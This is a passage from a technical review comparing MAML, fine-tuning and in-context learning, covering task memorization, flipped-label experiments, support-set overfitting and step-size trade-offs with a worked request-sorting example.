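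The number of training tasks also mattered. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalised only within it, and they needed many tasks from a wide cap to generalise to the whole sphere. For the request sorter, adding a thousand more online shops to the training data may therefore help less than adding a few hospitals and town councils.

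In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) meta-trained an in-context learner on small image datasets from several domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, and tested it on a domain left out of that training. In some cases this worked at least as well as training on one large dataset. The part of the network that processed the images had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so the left-out domain was not always completely new.

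MAML can help prepare an in-context learner for a new domain when a developer has only a few tasks from it. Wu and colleagues applied MAML with domains in place of tasks. The inner loop fine-tuned a transformer on some of a domain's tasks, and the outer loop improved its in-context predictions on others. On synthetic linear regression, this method beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning when given 64 tasks from the new domain, but only marginally when given 1,024.

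### Whether more gradient steps help on unfamiliar tasks

Finn and Levine argue that MAML should cope better with unfamiliar tasks than a model that learns its whole adaptation procedure. Gradient descent is a sensible way to reduce the error on almost any task, while a learned procedure may make sense only for tasks like those it was trained on.

In the one-weight example from earlier, MAML trained on two tasks with best values 1 and 3, and equal curvature, starts at 2. If a new task's best value is 10 and the step size is 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance, so five steps bring the weight to 9.75. A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the two training tasks would always choose a value between 1 and 3.

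Finn and Levine compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two meta-learners that learn more of the adaptation procedure than MAML does. All three did about equally well on familiar tasks. Finn and Levine then tested them on sine waves with larger amplitudes and different phases from those in training, and on stretched or slanted Omniglot characters. MAML was more accurate on these unfamiliar tasks, and on the sine waves it kept improving beyond the five gradient steps used in training.

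Small changes to the one-weight example show the limits of the argument. If the new task's loss has a curvature of 5, each step multiplies the distance to the best value by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5. The weight overshoots further with every step, so adaptation makes the model steadily worse. A smaller step size would solve this, but the user has to know that it is needed.

Adaptation can also fail when the support set is misleading. Suppose the true best value for the weight is 10, but the few examples available point to 12. Starting from 2, the weight moves to 7, 9.5 and 10.75, and then approaches 12. It is closest to 10 after the second step, and further steps make it less accurate while the error on the support set keeps falling.

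Good starting weights can prevent much of this overfitting. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, Finn and Levine used MAML to train starting weights for five steps of adaptation, then ran 100 steps, and accuracy on new drawings did not fall. A network with random starting weights fitted the 20 support drawings perfectly but did very badly on new ones. Gradient descent alone therefore doesn't explain MAML's resistance to overfitting, and there is no reason to expect the same resistance from a language model fine-tuned without MAML.

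Prompting doesn't require choosing a step size. *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021), which compares MAML with training a language model to use examples in its prompt, points out that gradient-based adaptation is very sensitive to such settings. A user with only five examples has none to spare for tuning these settings.

The comparison with SNAIL and MetaNet is also old and uses simple tasks. It supports MAML over those two methods from 2017, but it doesn't show that MAML would generalise better than a modern transformer trained on a wide range of tasks. Goddard and colleagues' transformers generalised well beyond their training tasks without any gradient steps, so a learned procedure is not always as limited as the Bayesian learner in the example.

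### When ordinary fine-tuning beats MAML

In a 2019 comparison of image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that MAML often did better than fine-tuning when the test tasks resembled the training tasks and the network was shallow. The advantage shrank with deeper networks or less familiar tasks, and fine-tuning sometimes did better. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn tried to explain these results in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (2023).

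They compared first-order MAML, Reptile and a simple form of fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, then gave it a new last layer for each new task and trained only that layer. This is much more limited than the usual fine-tuning of a language model, which can change weights throughout the network.

The experiments used a network with four convolutional layers and two deeper networks, ResNet-10 and ResNet-18. The tasks were 5-way 1-shot and came from miniImageNet or a collection of about 12,000 bird photographs. All three methods did worse under distribution shift, when they were trained on one collection and tested on the other.

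Their explanation is that the two methods optimise different things. An ordinary classifier has to tell all the training classes apart at once, so it needs features that distinguish many kinds of objects. MAML's outer loop evaluates the network only after it has adapted to a few classes at a time, so narrower features may be enough. This specialisation helps when new tasks resemble the training tasks, but on different tasks the ordinary classifier's broader features are more likely to include something useful.

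To measure how broad the features were, Huisman and colleagues froze each trained network and added an output layer for all the test classes together. They trained this layer on 60% of the images from those classes and measured its accuracy on the other 40%. Features from ordinary training gave the best accuracy in every setting, and MAML's features became less useful for this test as the network got deeper.

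But networks with broader features were not reliably better at few-shot learning. Across the three methods, the correlation between this measure and few-shot accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.53, depending on the datasets. For MAML alone, it was −0.85 when training on miniImageNet and testing on birds, but 0.90 when the datasets were swapped. Each single-method correlation came from only 15 trained networks, five of each type. With the four-layer network, MAML also had the best few-shot accuracy of the three methods in every setting, including after a shift. The explanation is therefore plausible, especially for deeper networks, but the experiments don't establish it.

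They also trained MAML with different numbers of support examples per class and then tested it with only one. The more examples it had in training, the worse it did. A developer who expects five sorted requests from each firm should therefore use about five in meta-training, even if the training firms have supplied hundreds.

### Learning facts and patterns with language models

For language models, the main comparison is between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The documents described invented people or used nonsense words, so the model could not already know the answers.

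One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description during fine-tuning, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the dataset in the prompt, the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing among the four names offered would get 25% right. It tended to choose names that had appeared after descriptions in training, even when they were wrong.

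The size of the difference depended on the test:

- On 100 nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting was better at reversing the statement, but by less than with the celebrities.
- With 69 examples of two statements that together imply a third, fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did much better still.
- The largest test had 2,200 documents about 110 invented categories. Prompting was moderately better overall, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. On categories for which the documents gave only a single fact, it had almost no advantage.

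After fine-tuning on the large dataset, the model reversed some statements correctly, perhaps because related facts in other documents supported the answer. A smaller version of the model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, so the advantage of prompting depends on the model as well as the task.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a language model rewrite the training statements, reverse them and work out their consequences, then adding the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than prompting.

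Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested how well 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights learn artificial languages, each defined by a set of grammar rules. A model received between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt, up to the prompt's length limit. It then had to give higher probabilities to new valid strings than to invalid ones that differed by a single edit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

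After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 strings, seven models scored at least 0.75 and two scored below 0.6. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models, although prompting came close with Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Prompting did especially badly when the strings were made of tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining.

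To test distribution shift, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar rules without giving the models any new strings. Fine-tuning and in-context learning then performed about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. The two methods may not perform equally on ordinary text. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they found that fine-tuning generalised better to shifted data, as Mosbach and colleagues had in 2023.

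The results of these two studies are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of generalisation. Ghosh and colleagues mostly tested models on more examples of the same pattern, which fine-tuning directly trains. Lampinen and colleagues asked the model to use facts in a direction or combination it had not seen. Fine-tuning on "name, then description" makes the description more likely after the name but does not directly train the reverse. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can use either part to look up the other.

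The models and the amounts of data also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, none with more than 13 billion weights. Both groups found that unfamiliar words or tokens made prompting less accurate. In a preliminary test on a made-up mathematical procedure, Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, and that fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

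For a firm with hundreds of sorted requests and more of the same kind arriving every day, the evidence favours fine-tuning. If the firm instead has a policy document saying that damaged routers go to the returns desk, and an employee asks what the returns desk handles, the document should be in the prompt. Neither study tested MAML. All the fine-tuning began from ordinary pretrained weights, so these results don't show whether MAML's outer loop would help a model infer the reverse of what it has learned.

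### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. High query volume is a weaker reason to fine-tune when the provider caches the demonstrations. Any meta-trained model also needs to be checked for task memorization.

| Conditions | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights | Prompting | It needs only control of the input |
| About ten examples or fewer, few queries | Prompting | There is no training to pay for and no step size to choose |
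| Dozens or hundreds of examples, similar queries, high volume, access to weights | Fine-tuning, perhaps with a few demonstrations in the prompt | It learns a stable pattern well and needs a shorter prompt |
| New facts that the model must reverse or combine, low volume | The facts in the prompt | The model can use them more flexibly |
| The same facts, high volume, access to weights | Fine-tuning on the facts and their written-out consequences | Later queries don't need the documents |
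| Rare codes or symbols, enough examples, access to weights | Fine-tuning | Prompting is more sensitive to unfamiliar tokens |
| Many small tasks of one kind, a small network, little shift | MAML, with the same number of support examples as in use | The outer loop can specialise in these tasks |
| Many small tasks, a deeper network, a large shift | Ordinary pretraining with a new last layer, compared with MAML | Broader features may suit unfamiliar tasks better |
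| A developer training an in-context learner for varied tasks | More kinds of task in training | More tasks of the same kind may not help outside that kind |

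## When the model ignores the examples

If the query alone is always enough to answer correctly in training, a model can memorize the training tasks instead of learning from the support set.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this failure with a system that suggests prescriptions to doctors. Each patient is a task. The query describes the patient's symptoms, and the support set is the patient's history of responses to earlier prescriptions. During meta-training, the system could learn to recognise its training patients and store what suits each of them in its weights. It would then prescribe accurately for them without using their histories. For a new patient, it could only suggest what usually suits people with those symptoms, like an ordinary model trained on everyone's data together. If the new patient's history included a severe reaction to the usual drug, the system might still suggest it.

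### Tasks that one model can solve without examples

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single model can solve them all without their support sets. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of two tasks with dogs and cats. In one, 0 means dog and 1 means cat, and in the other the numbers are swapped. A picture of a dog then has no fixed label, so the model has to use the support set.

The request sorter's tasks are mutually exclusive if two firms sort the same request differently and nothing in the request reveals the firm. But if every request begins with the firm's name, a network can memorize how each training firm sorts requests, use the name to pick the right rules, and ignore the sorted examples.

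Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once the query x and the weights θ are known, the support set D gives no further information about the prediction. This is harmless if the query alone is enough to find the right answer y, but it does harm when I(y; D | x), the information that the support set adds about the right answer, is much larger than the information that reaches the prediction.

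A model that has memorized its training tasks can still answer new queries from them, so testing the sorter on new requests from the training firms would not reveal the problem.

When MAML memorizes its training tasks, the starting weights already solve all of them, so the inner gradient is close to zero and θ′ is almost the same as θ. On a new task the gradient is larger, so MAML can still adapt somewhat, but the outer loop never prepared the starting weights for adaptation. A learner that reads its examples as input takes no gradient step, so it can't adapt in this way.

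### The first experiments

Yin and colleagues tested MAML and a conditional neural process, which averages its support set into a single vector. Both learned new sine waves easily. When the researchers added a code for the wave's amplitude to the input, both did worse. The code identified the wave during training, so the networks didn't need the examples, but it was random during testing.

A more realistic test used pictures of rotated objects. The network had to predict how far an object had turned from its standard position, which it couldn't determine for a new object without examples. But there were only 50 training objects, few enough for a network to memorize all their standard positions. The angles ran from 0 to 10. If they were evenly spread, always predicting 5 would give a mean squared error of about 8.3. The conditional neural process had an error of 8.48 on new objects, so its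 15 support examples were effectively useless.

For classification, the researchers gave each Omniglot character a fixed label throughout meta-training, instead of a new one in each task. They did the same with the classes of miniImageNet. They also tested a remedy called meta-regularization, which penalises information stored in the weights:

| Test on new tasks | Learner | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
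|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation, mean squared error | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Object rotation, mean squared error | Conditional neural process | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot accuracy | MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot accuracy | MAML | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot accuracy | MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The clearest sign of memorization was MAML's accuracy on the training tasks before any adaptation. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, this accuracy was 99.2%, so the support set could add at most 0.8 points. With meta-regularization, it was 5.0%, the same as guessing, and nearly all the training accuracy came from the support set.

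In the rotation test, the networks that memorized had lower training error than the ones that adapted, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest training error would have chosen one that memorized.

Later results make the problem look less severe in some settings. Rajendran and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the rotation error of 2.26, even with the published code. They also found that removing ordinary weight decay from the MAML baseline cut its error from 5.39 to 3.74. On 5-way Omniglot with fixed labels, MAML still reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters when they stopped training early. Fixed labels therefore don't always lead to memorization, especially when there are many training tasks.

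### How the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to shuffle a task's class labels each time it appears in meta-training, so a network that has memorized "this character is number 7" will usually be wrong. In tests by Rajendran and colleagues on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, MAML scored 30.2% with fixed groups of classes and fixed labels, and 42.7% when only the labels within each group changed. Drawing new groups as well raised accuracy to 46.0%, so most of the gain came from shuffling the labels.

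Shuffling only works if the labels are arbitrary. A developer could replace the request sorter's category names with A, B and C and reassign the letters for every training task, but the model would then lose the information in the names. A developer can't shuffle prescriptions, because the model has to learn the link between a drug and a symptom.

When the answers are numbers, the developer can add noise to the labels. Each task gets a random shift ε, which applies to every label in both its support set and its query set. Suppose an object's correct label is 3 and the shift is 2. The right answer is now 5, and the network can find the shift only by comparing the support pictures with their labels. Independent noise on each label would not work, because the support set would contain no clue to the shift in the query. Rajendran and colleagues call such changes meta-augmentation and prove that,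 if the original example and shift can be recovered from the new one,

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y′ is the shifted label. Four equally likely shifts add two bits of uncertainty, which the network has to resolve from the support set. In the rotation test, such shifts reduced the error of MAML without weight decay from 3.74 to 2.34. The amount of noise needs tuning, since shifts drawn from a continuous range made MAML underfit.

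Meta-regularization leaves the data alone. It draws each penalised weight from a bell curve with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and adds a cost for moving away from a standard bell curve. For one weight, the cost is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 stores a fairly precise value and adds about 3.8. Memorizing 50 objects takes many precise weights, so the network incurs a smaller penalty if it gets the information from the support set. The penalty covers only weights that the inner loop doesn't adapt, so the network can still use its examples freely. Ordinary weight decay on all the weights helped much less, lowering the conditional neural process's error from 8.48 to 6.86.

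This method can handle prescriptions, but the developer must choose which weights to penalize and how strongly. The network memorizes if the penalty is too weak, and can't store what the tasks have in common if it is too strong. The gain may also be modest. On miniImageNet, the regularized network reached 43.6% accuracy, compared with 41.1% from matching each picture to its nearest neighbour in the support set.

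Two other remedies change MAML's training procedure. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) rewards MAML for adapting to different weights on different tasks. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) adds noise to the gradient in the inner loop, the outer loop or both, to steer training away from the memorizing solution.

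### When the learning procedure itself overfits

Rajendran and colleagues distinguish memorization from learner overfitting, in which the model does use its support set, but in a way that works only on the training tasks. On miniImageNet with fixed labels, MAML showed one failure or the other depending only on the random seed.

Accuracy on the training tasks distinguishes memorization from learner overfitting. A memorizing model is accurate on these tasks before it sees the support set. A model with learner overfitting becomes accurate on them only after adaptation, and it still performs poorly on new tasks. More varied training tasks help with both problems, while a penalty aimed only at memorization may leave learner overfitting in place. Support-set overfitting is a separate problem caused by accidental patterns in the new task's own examples.

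### Recognising a task from its demonstrations

Language models learn from text in which labels usually have their ordinary meanings. A review labelled "positive" is nearly always favourable, so a model can often label reviews without using the way the demonstrations pair texts with labels. The demonstrations may only show it which familiar task the user wants.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones to test whether language models need correct labels. They used six models with up to 175 billion weights, two ways of scoring answers, and usually 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Demonstrations with random labels were still much better than none, because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. The models used the demonstrations but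 largely ignored which label went with which text.

MetaICL, which had been fine-tuned on prompts with demonstrations from many tasks, had the smallest drop, 0.1 to 0.9 points. This resembles task memorization, because a model can do well without learning the pairings if labels keep their usual meanings in all the training tasks. More training on demonstrations may therefore make a model less responsive to them.

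But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because they follow no rule. In Bayesian terms, some of them support the labels' usual meanings and others contradict them, so the evidence roughly cancels and the answer depends mostly on the prior. Flipped labels are a stronger test. Every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", so a model that learns from the pairings should reverse its answers.

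Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 demonstrations per class and scoring the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. Small models' accuracy changed little. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31%, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%. Instruction tuning made them better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but less likely to go against a word's usual meaning.

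### Retests on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With flipped labels it scored 47.4%, so it followed the demonstrations about half the time. The flipped examples disrupted its usual answers but did not get it to adopt the new rule.

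Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the same conflict in Qwen3 base models. Their margin is the natural logarithm of the demonstrated label's probability divided by the other label's probability. With twelve flipped demonstrations, the margin rose from −0.03 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.05 in the 8-billion-parameter model, which means the larger model favoured the demonstrated label by a factor of about 2.9.

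They also split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the words' meanings. In the largest model, these were 3.90 and 2.85. The two parts add together when the labels are normal and oppose each other when the labels are flipped, which leaves a margin of 1.05. In an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion weights, both parts were about 2.5 times as large as in its base model, so they were almost as evenly balanced as before.

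Recent models don't ignore labels altogether. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight demonstrations that all had the same label. Accuracy on queries from the other class fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that replacing demonstrations with other correct ones, such as reviews containing "I can't say", could make a model less accurate than it was with no demonstrations.

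The models in these flipped-label retests are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may follow unfamiliar examples better. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), three commercial models had to find a word two steps away in a graph that they could learn only from the prompt. All three improved substantially with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. But unlike the flipped-label tests, this task had no familiar answer that competed with the examples.

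### What happens when the examples are removed or replaced

Removing or replacing the examples barely changes the accuracy of a model that ignores its support set. The table shows this for MAML and two prompted language models. The GPT-5 figures come from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), and the Llama figures from Krishna Kumar.

| Model and task | Correct examples | No examples | Flipped labels |
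|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, Omniglot training tasks with fixed labels | Nearly 100% | 99.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with medium reasoning, forecasting which research idea succeeds | 59.0% | 59.6% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, film reviews | 92.5% | 90.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, spotting duplicate questions | 78.4% | 40.6% | 71.6% |

The two Llama rows show why removing the examples is not a sufficient test. With film reviews, removing the examples made little difference because the model could already do the task, but flipping their labels had a large effect. With duplicate questions, the model needed the examples, yet it did nearly as well when all their labels were wrong. Someone who tried only one of these changes would draw the wrong conclusion about one of the tasks.

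An unchanged score can also mean that the examples contained little useful information. GPT-5's prompt included the same three forecasts before every question, and these may not help with other research ideas. The test is most informative when the examples should change the answer.

### Corrections and safety rules

Suppose the firm learns that swollen batteries can catch fire, so requests that mention one must now go to a safety desk instead of "Refund/Exchange". The firm adds two such requests to the prompt to show the new rule. An agent that has only recognised the general task of sorting requests will keep sending them to "Refund/Exchange". Its answers will look reasonable because they were right until the rule changed.

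The usual accuracy test can miss this. If 2 of 100 test requests mention a swollen battery, an agent that gets only those two wrong scores 98%, well above the 95% that Anthropic suggests as a threshold. The firm needs a separate score for requests where the rule changes the answer. It should also remove the rule's examples from the prompt and check that those answers change back.

The model is especially likely to ignore examples of local safety rules because these rules often contradict what is normal elsewhere. It starts with a strong prior for the usual answer, and the firm may have only one or two incidents to use as demonstrations. Stating the rule in words should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that disregarded a rule stated in the problem and relied on memorized knowledge instead. For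 a risk as serious as fire, the firm can also use ordinary software to send every request that mentions a swollen battery to a person, whatever category the model chooses.

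## When the model follows a few examples too closely

A model that does use its examples can still overfit to them, a failure called support-set overfitting. A few examples contain chance patterns as well as useful information. No learner can fully separate the two in a small sample, so it has to balance its starting assumptions against the evidence in the examples.

### How far to move towards the examples

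Suppose the request sorter also tells customers how long a refund will take. For each firm, it has to learn one number, the average wait. Across firms, this average has mean 10 days and variance τ². Individual refund times vary around their firm's average with variance σ². The model starts with an estimate of 10 days and moves it a fraction α of the way towards the mean of K past refund times from the firm. With α = 0 the examples have no effect, and with α = 1 the estimate equals their mean.

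Let d be the firm's true average minus 10, and let e be the error in the mean of the K examples, which has variance σ²/K. The model should move by d but moves by α(d + e), so it ends up wrong by αe − (1 − α)d. Since d and e are independent and both average zero, the expected squared error is

(1 − α)²τ² + α²σ²/K

The (1 − α)² term is the cost of moving too little, and the α² term is the cost of following noise. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best compromise:

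α = τ²/(τ² + σ²/K)

Now let τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. A firm's average is then typically about one day from 10, and a single refund is typically about two days from its firm's average.

| Fraction moved (α) | Error with one example | Error with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

With one example, the best fraction is 0.2. If that refund took 14 days, the model should predict 10.8 days for the firm's next one. Even the best fraction only lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.8, while fitting the example fully raises it to 4.0. Adapting increases the error whenever α is more than twice its best value.

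With 16 examples, most of the noise averages out and the best fraction is 0.8. A model tuned for 16 examples but given only one has an error of 2.6, which is higher than if it had not adapted at all. Tuning a model for one example and then giving it 16 does less harm. Its error is 0.65, which is over three times the lowest possible but still lower than with no adaptation.

An ideal in-context learner makes the same compromise. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives exactly this estimate. So does ridge regression, which Raventós and colleagues' small transformers approximated after training on enough tasks. For a single weight with every input equal to 1, ridge regression gives K/(K + σ²) times the mean of the examples, which matches the α above when τ² = 1. An in-context learner can raise α as K grows because its input contains all the examples, whereas a gradient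 step on the average loss moves the estimate the same fraction of the way toward their mean for one example as for 16.

It is less clear that language models make this compromise, because nobody knows what τ² and σ² would be for the text they trained on.

### When conditions change after training

The value of α suits the training conditions, whether it comes from a step size or from attention weights. The table shows what happens to the refund model when one of those conditions changes.

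| Trained for | Used with | Error | No adaptation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 | The same | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One example, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 | Noisier examples (σ² = 16) | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One example, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 | Firms that are more alike (τ² = 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One example, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 | Firms that differ more (τ² = 9) | 5.92 | 9.00 | 2.77 |

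Adaptation does harm when the examples are noisier, or the firms more alike, than in training. When the firms differ more than they did in training, adapting still helps, but the model adapts much too little. The same α can therefore be too large for one new population of tasks and too small for another.

A learner cannot tell how noisy a single example is, so neither method can adjust for the noise level when K = 1. With several examples, an in-context learner could estimate the noise from their spread if its training tasks had different amounts of noise. MAML with a fixed step size cannot make this adjustment.

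*Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (2021) tested few-shot image classifiers on tasks that differed increasingly from the training tasks. Accuracy declined, and the ranking of the methods depended on the size of the shift. A developer who has seen no tasks from the new population can't know how large the shift is, so they can't tell which method to choose.

### Step count, step size and adapted weights

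For gradient descent, α depends on both the step size and the number of steps. If each step covers a fraction a of the remaining distance to the examples' mean, n steps cover 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Here is the refund model with one example and a = 0.2:

| Steps | Fraction moved | Expected error | Value of τ² for which this fraction is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 2.25 |
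| 3 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 3.20 | 33 |

The error on the example itself shrinks with every step, so the user can't tell from it when to stop. The last column gives the same result in Bayesian terms. Ten steps would be right only if the firms varied 33 times as much as they do.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that, for linear regression with squared error, a few gradient steps from θ lead to exactly the weights that are most probable given the examples and a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. Stopping early therefore favours weights close to θ. For a neural network this is only an analogy, because the weights reached after a few steps need not be the most probable ones for any such prior.

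The experiments on step count look more reassuring than the table, but they used data without noise. As described earlier, Finn and Levine ran MAML for 100 steps on Omniglot without losing accuracy. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) also reports that MAML kept improving on new sine waves when it took more steps than in training, though less steadily than the paper's own method. The sine-wave points lie exactly on the curve and Omniglot's labels are correct, so σ² = 0 and the best α is 1. These results may not carry over to requests sorted by a hurried clerk.

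Choosing the step size is a more obvious difficulty. Zintgraf and colleagues tried inner step sizes from 0.000001 to 10 on the sine waves, and MAML did well only in a small part of this range. The outer step size matters too. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), which tests few-shot methods on classifying crops from satellite data, reports that the two step sizes interact in complex ways and that good combinations are hard to find.

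Adapting more weights can also increase overfitting. Suppose the refund model has ten weights, each learned from one noisy example, but only one of them differs between firms. With α = 0.2, adapting any of the other nine fits noise and adds 0.16 to the error. Adapting all ten gives a total error of 2.24, compared with 0.8 for adapting only the one that varies.

Bernacchia (2021), in *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, derives a related formula for one-step MAML in linear regression with p weights. The error from not knowing the new task is proportional to

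(1 − α)² + α²(p + 1)/K

which is lowest at α = 1/(1 + (p + 1)/K). With 20 examples, this is 0.87 for two weights but only 0.25 for 60 weights. Noise in the labels lowers the best step size further. The (p + 1)/K term is there even without label noise, because a few random inputs give an imprecise picture of which direction to move in.

Bernacchia also found that the best inner step size during meta-training can be negative, so that the inner loop moves the weights away from fitting the support set. This always holds in his model when there are more weights than query examples across all the training tasks. A negative step makes the adapted predictions depend more strongly on the starting weights, so noise in the query labels disturbs those weights less. The best step size for adapting to a new task is still positive, so the two step sizes need not be equal. When there are fewer weights than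 query examples and the number of training tasks is very large, the training step size no longer matters, so the result is mainly relevant to small datasets.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the effect of adapting fewer weights in real networks. Their method, CAVIA, gives the network a few additional inputs called context parameters. The inner loop changes only these, and the outer loop trains everything else. On sine waves that differed in two properties, amplitude and phase, CAVIA's mean squared error was 0.84 with one context parameter and 0.21 with two. MAML, which adapted about 1,600 weights, had an error of 0.33, or 0.23 at best when it also received additional inputs.

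On miniImageNet, they made the networks wider to see whether the methods would overfit:

| Method and filters per layer | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, 32 | 48.1% | 63.2% |
| MAML, 64 | 44.7% | 61.9% |
| CAVIA, 32 | 47.2% | 59.1% |
| CAVIA, 128 | 49.8% | 64.6% |
| CAVIA, 512 | 51.8% | 65.9% |

MAML did worse with a wider network, while CAVIA, which adapts only 100 parameters, improved. This fits the formula, but the MAML comparison is weak. MAML's 32-filter figures are those Finn and colleagues published for first-order MAML, and Zintgraf and colleagues did not tune the settings for the wider network. With 32 filters, CAVIA was clearly worse than MAML in the 5-shot case, so adapting too few parameters can hurt when there are more examples.

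### Support sets of the wrong size

The error of 2.6 above came from a mismatch between the support sets in training and in use. Experiments mostly support making the two the same size, including the MAML experiment by Huisman and colleagues described earlier. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) describe the same general pattern for ProtoNet, which uses class averages and takes no gradient steps, so the problem isn't limited to MAML. They propose a variant of ProtoNet that is less sensitive to the number of support examples used in training.

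If the developer doesn't know how many examples each firm will supply, varying the number in meta-training may not help. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) tried this with tasks in which some classes had more examples than others. MAML and ProtoNet mostly did better after standard training with a fixed number, even when the researchers trained them on five times as many tasks. Two other methods gained slightly from varied numbers when the test tasks had between one and nine examples per class. Varying K without also letting the model adjust its α may produce a compromise that suits no particular K.

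Matching has one known exception. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) studies MAML with an added penalty that makes it resist deliberately altered images. The penalty makes the network's features less varied, and training with more examples than the test tasks provide partly offsets this.

### Order, recent labels and common labels

A prompt has no step size, but arbitrary choices in how it is arranged can still change the answer. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that large language models tended to predict labels that appeared near the end of the prompt (recency bias) or most often in it (majority-label bias). In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same demonstrations could reduce accuracy from near the best known result to chance.

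If the last three demonstrations in the request sorter's prompt happen to be refunds, recency bias would make the model more likely to sort an unclear complaint into "Refund/Exchange". This is overfitting to an accident, because the order is unrelated to the firm's requests. However, if seven of nine demonstrations are refunds because most of the firm's requests are refunds, the model is right to favor that label. The count may not reflect the firm's requests if somebody picked the demonstrations by hand.

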